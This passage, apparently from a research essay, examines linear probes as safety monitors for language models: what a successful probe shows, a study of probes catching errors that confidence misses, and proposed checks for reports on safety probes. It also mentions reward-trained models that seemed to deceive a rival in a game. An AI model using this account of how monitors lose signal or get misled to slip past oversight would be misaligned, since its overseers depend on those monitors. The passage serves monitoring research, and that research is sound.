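Another defence of linear probes is that a successful one can show that the network has done a difficult computation. Suppose a model receives a large number n, the product of two primes, and a linear probe reliably reads the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. A linear probe can't factorise n, so the network must have done nearly all of the computation, even if it never uses that remainder. Similarly, a probe that reads the solution to a hard planning problem would show that the model had solved it.

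This reasoning is sound if the answers are new and neither appear in the input nor follow easily from it. Jayabahu's game would not meet these conditions, because the prompt states the bit. When the conditions are met, a probe that finds the answer shows that the model computed it. If the probe finds nothing, the model may still have computed the answer and stored it in another form. The reasoning therefore supports using probes to discover dangerous abilities, but gives little support for using them to rule such abilities out.

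### Errors that confidence misses

The final defence is that probes can add something to simpler monitors. The simplest is the model's confidence, the probability of its most likely next token. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained linear probes to find tokens on which a model's loss was higher than expected from its confidence and the length of its activation. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.549, but controlling for confidence and length reduced it to 0.282. Across 13 models, these controls removed 58% of the correlation on average, so an ordinary probe here mostly measures confidence.

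The remaining correlation passed several checks. With shuffled labels, the correlation was 0.014. Carmichael also trained a small nonlinear network to predict the loss from the last layer. Also controlling for the network's predictions reduced the correlation in GPT-2 small from 0.290, at the best layer, to 0.099. The middle layer therefore made available some information about errors that this network did not find in the last layer.

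The probe's direction lay mostly outside the activation's main sources of variance. The ten strongest principal components contained 3.7% of its squared length, compared with 1.3% for a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Information that matters for monitoring can thus lie in low-variance directions, as the fourth premise suggests, but a probe trained with suitable labels can still find it.

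Some models barely had this signal. The correlation was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but only 0.093 in the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.091, and nonlinear probes helped only a little. In Pythia 1.4B it fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, although the model's predictions kept improving. A monitor that works on one model may therefore have almost no signal to use in another, or in a later version of the same model.

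Carmichael then applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to question answering. When the probes flagged 20% of answers, the errors they caught that confidence had missed made up 10.9–13.4% of all errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Flagging 20% of answers at random would also catch some of these errors. If confidence catches 40% of all errors, for example, random flags would catch a fifth of the remaining 60%, or 12% of the total. The correlations, with their controls, are the stronger evidence that probes add information beyond confidence.

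### What a report on a safety probe should add

A single score cannot tell readers which of these situations they are in. Four additions would help:

1. **Removal tests.** Remove the property with a method such as LEACE, and report how much the behaviour changes, with an error range and the random-subspace control described earlier. A probe whose property can be removed without effect may still be a useful alarm, but it is poor evidence about how the model works.
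2. **Structure within each class.** Give separate scores for each kind of lie or harm, and check what varies among examples with the same label. Two of Jayabahu's reward-trained models seemed to deceive the rival about half the time. Splitting the trials by the true bit showed that each model always gave the rival the same answer, whatever the truth was.
3. **Shifted data.** Include new sources and styles, and at least one test in which a likely shortcut points the wrong way, such as an obedient lie. Fix the threshold beforehand and report the catch rate and false-alarm rate as well as AUROC, together with the text-only floor.
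4. **A search of the remainder.** Search what is left after the removal, following the steps given earlier. Then swap the remainders of harmful and harmless inputs while keeping the probe's output fixed. If the model's behaviour follows the remainder, the probe is missing something that matters, however high its score.
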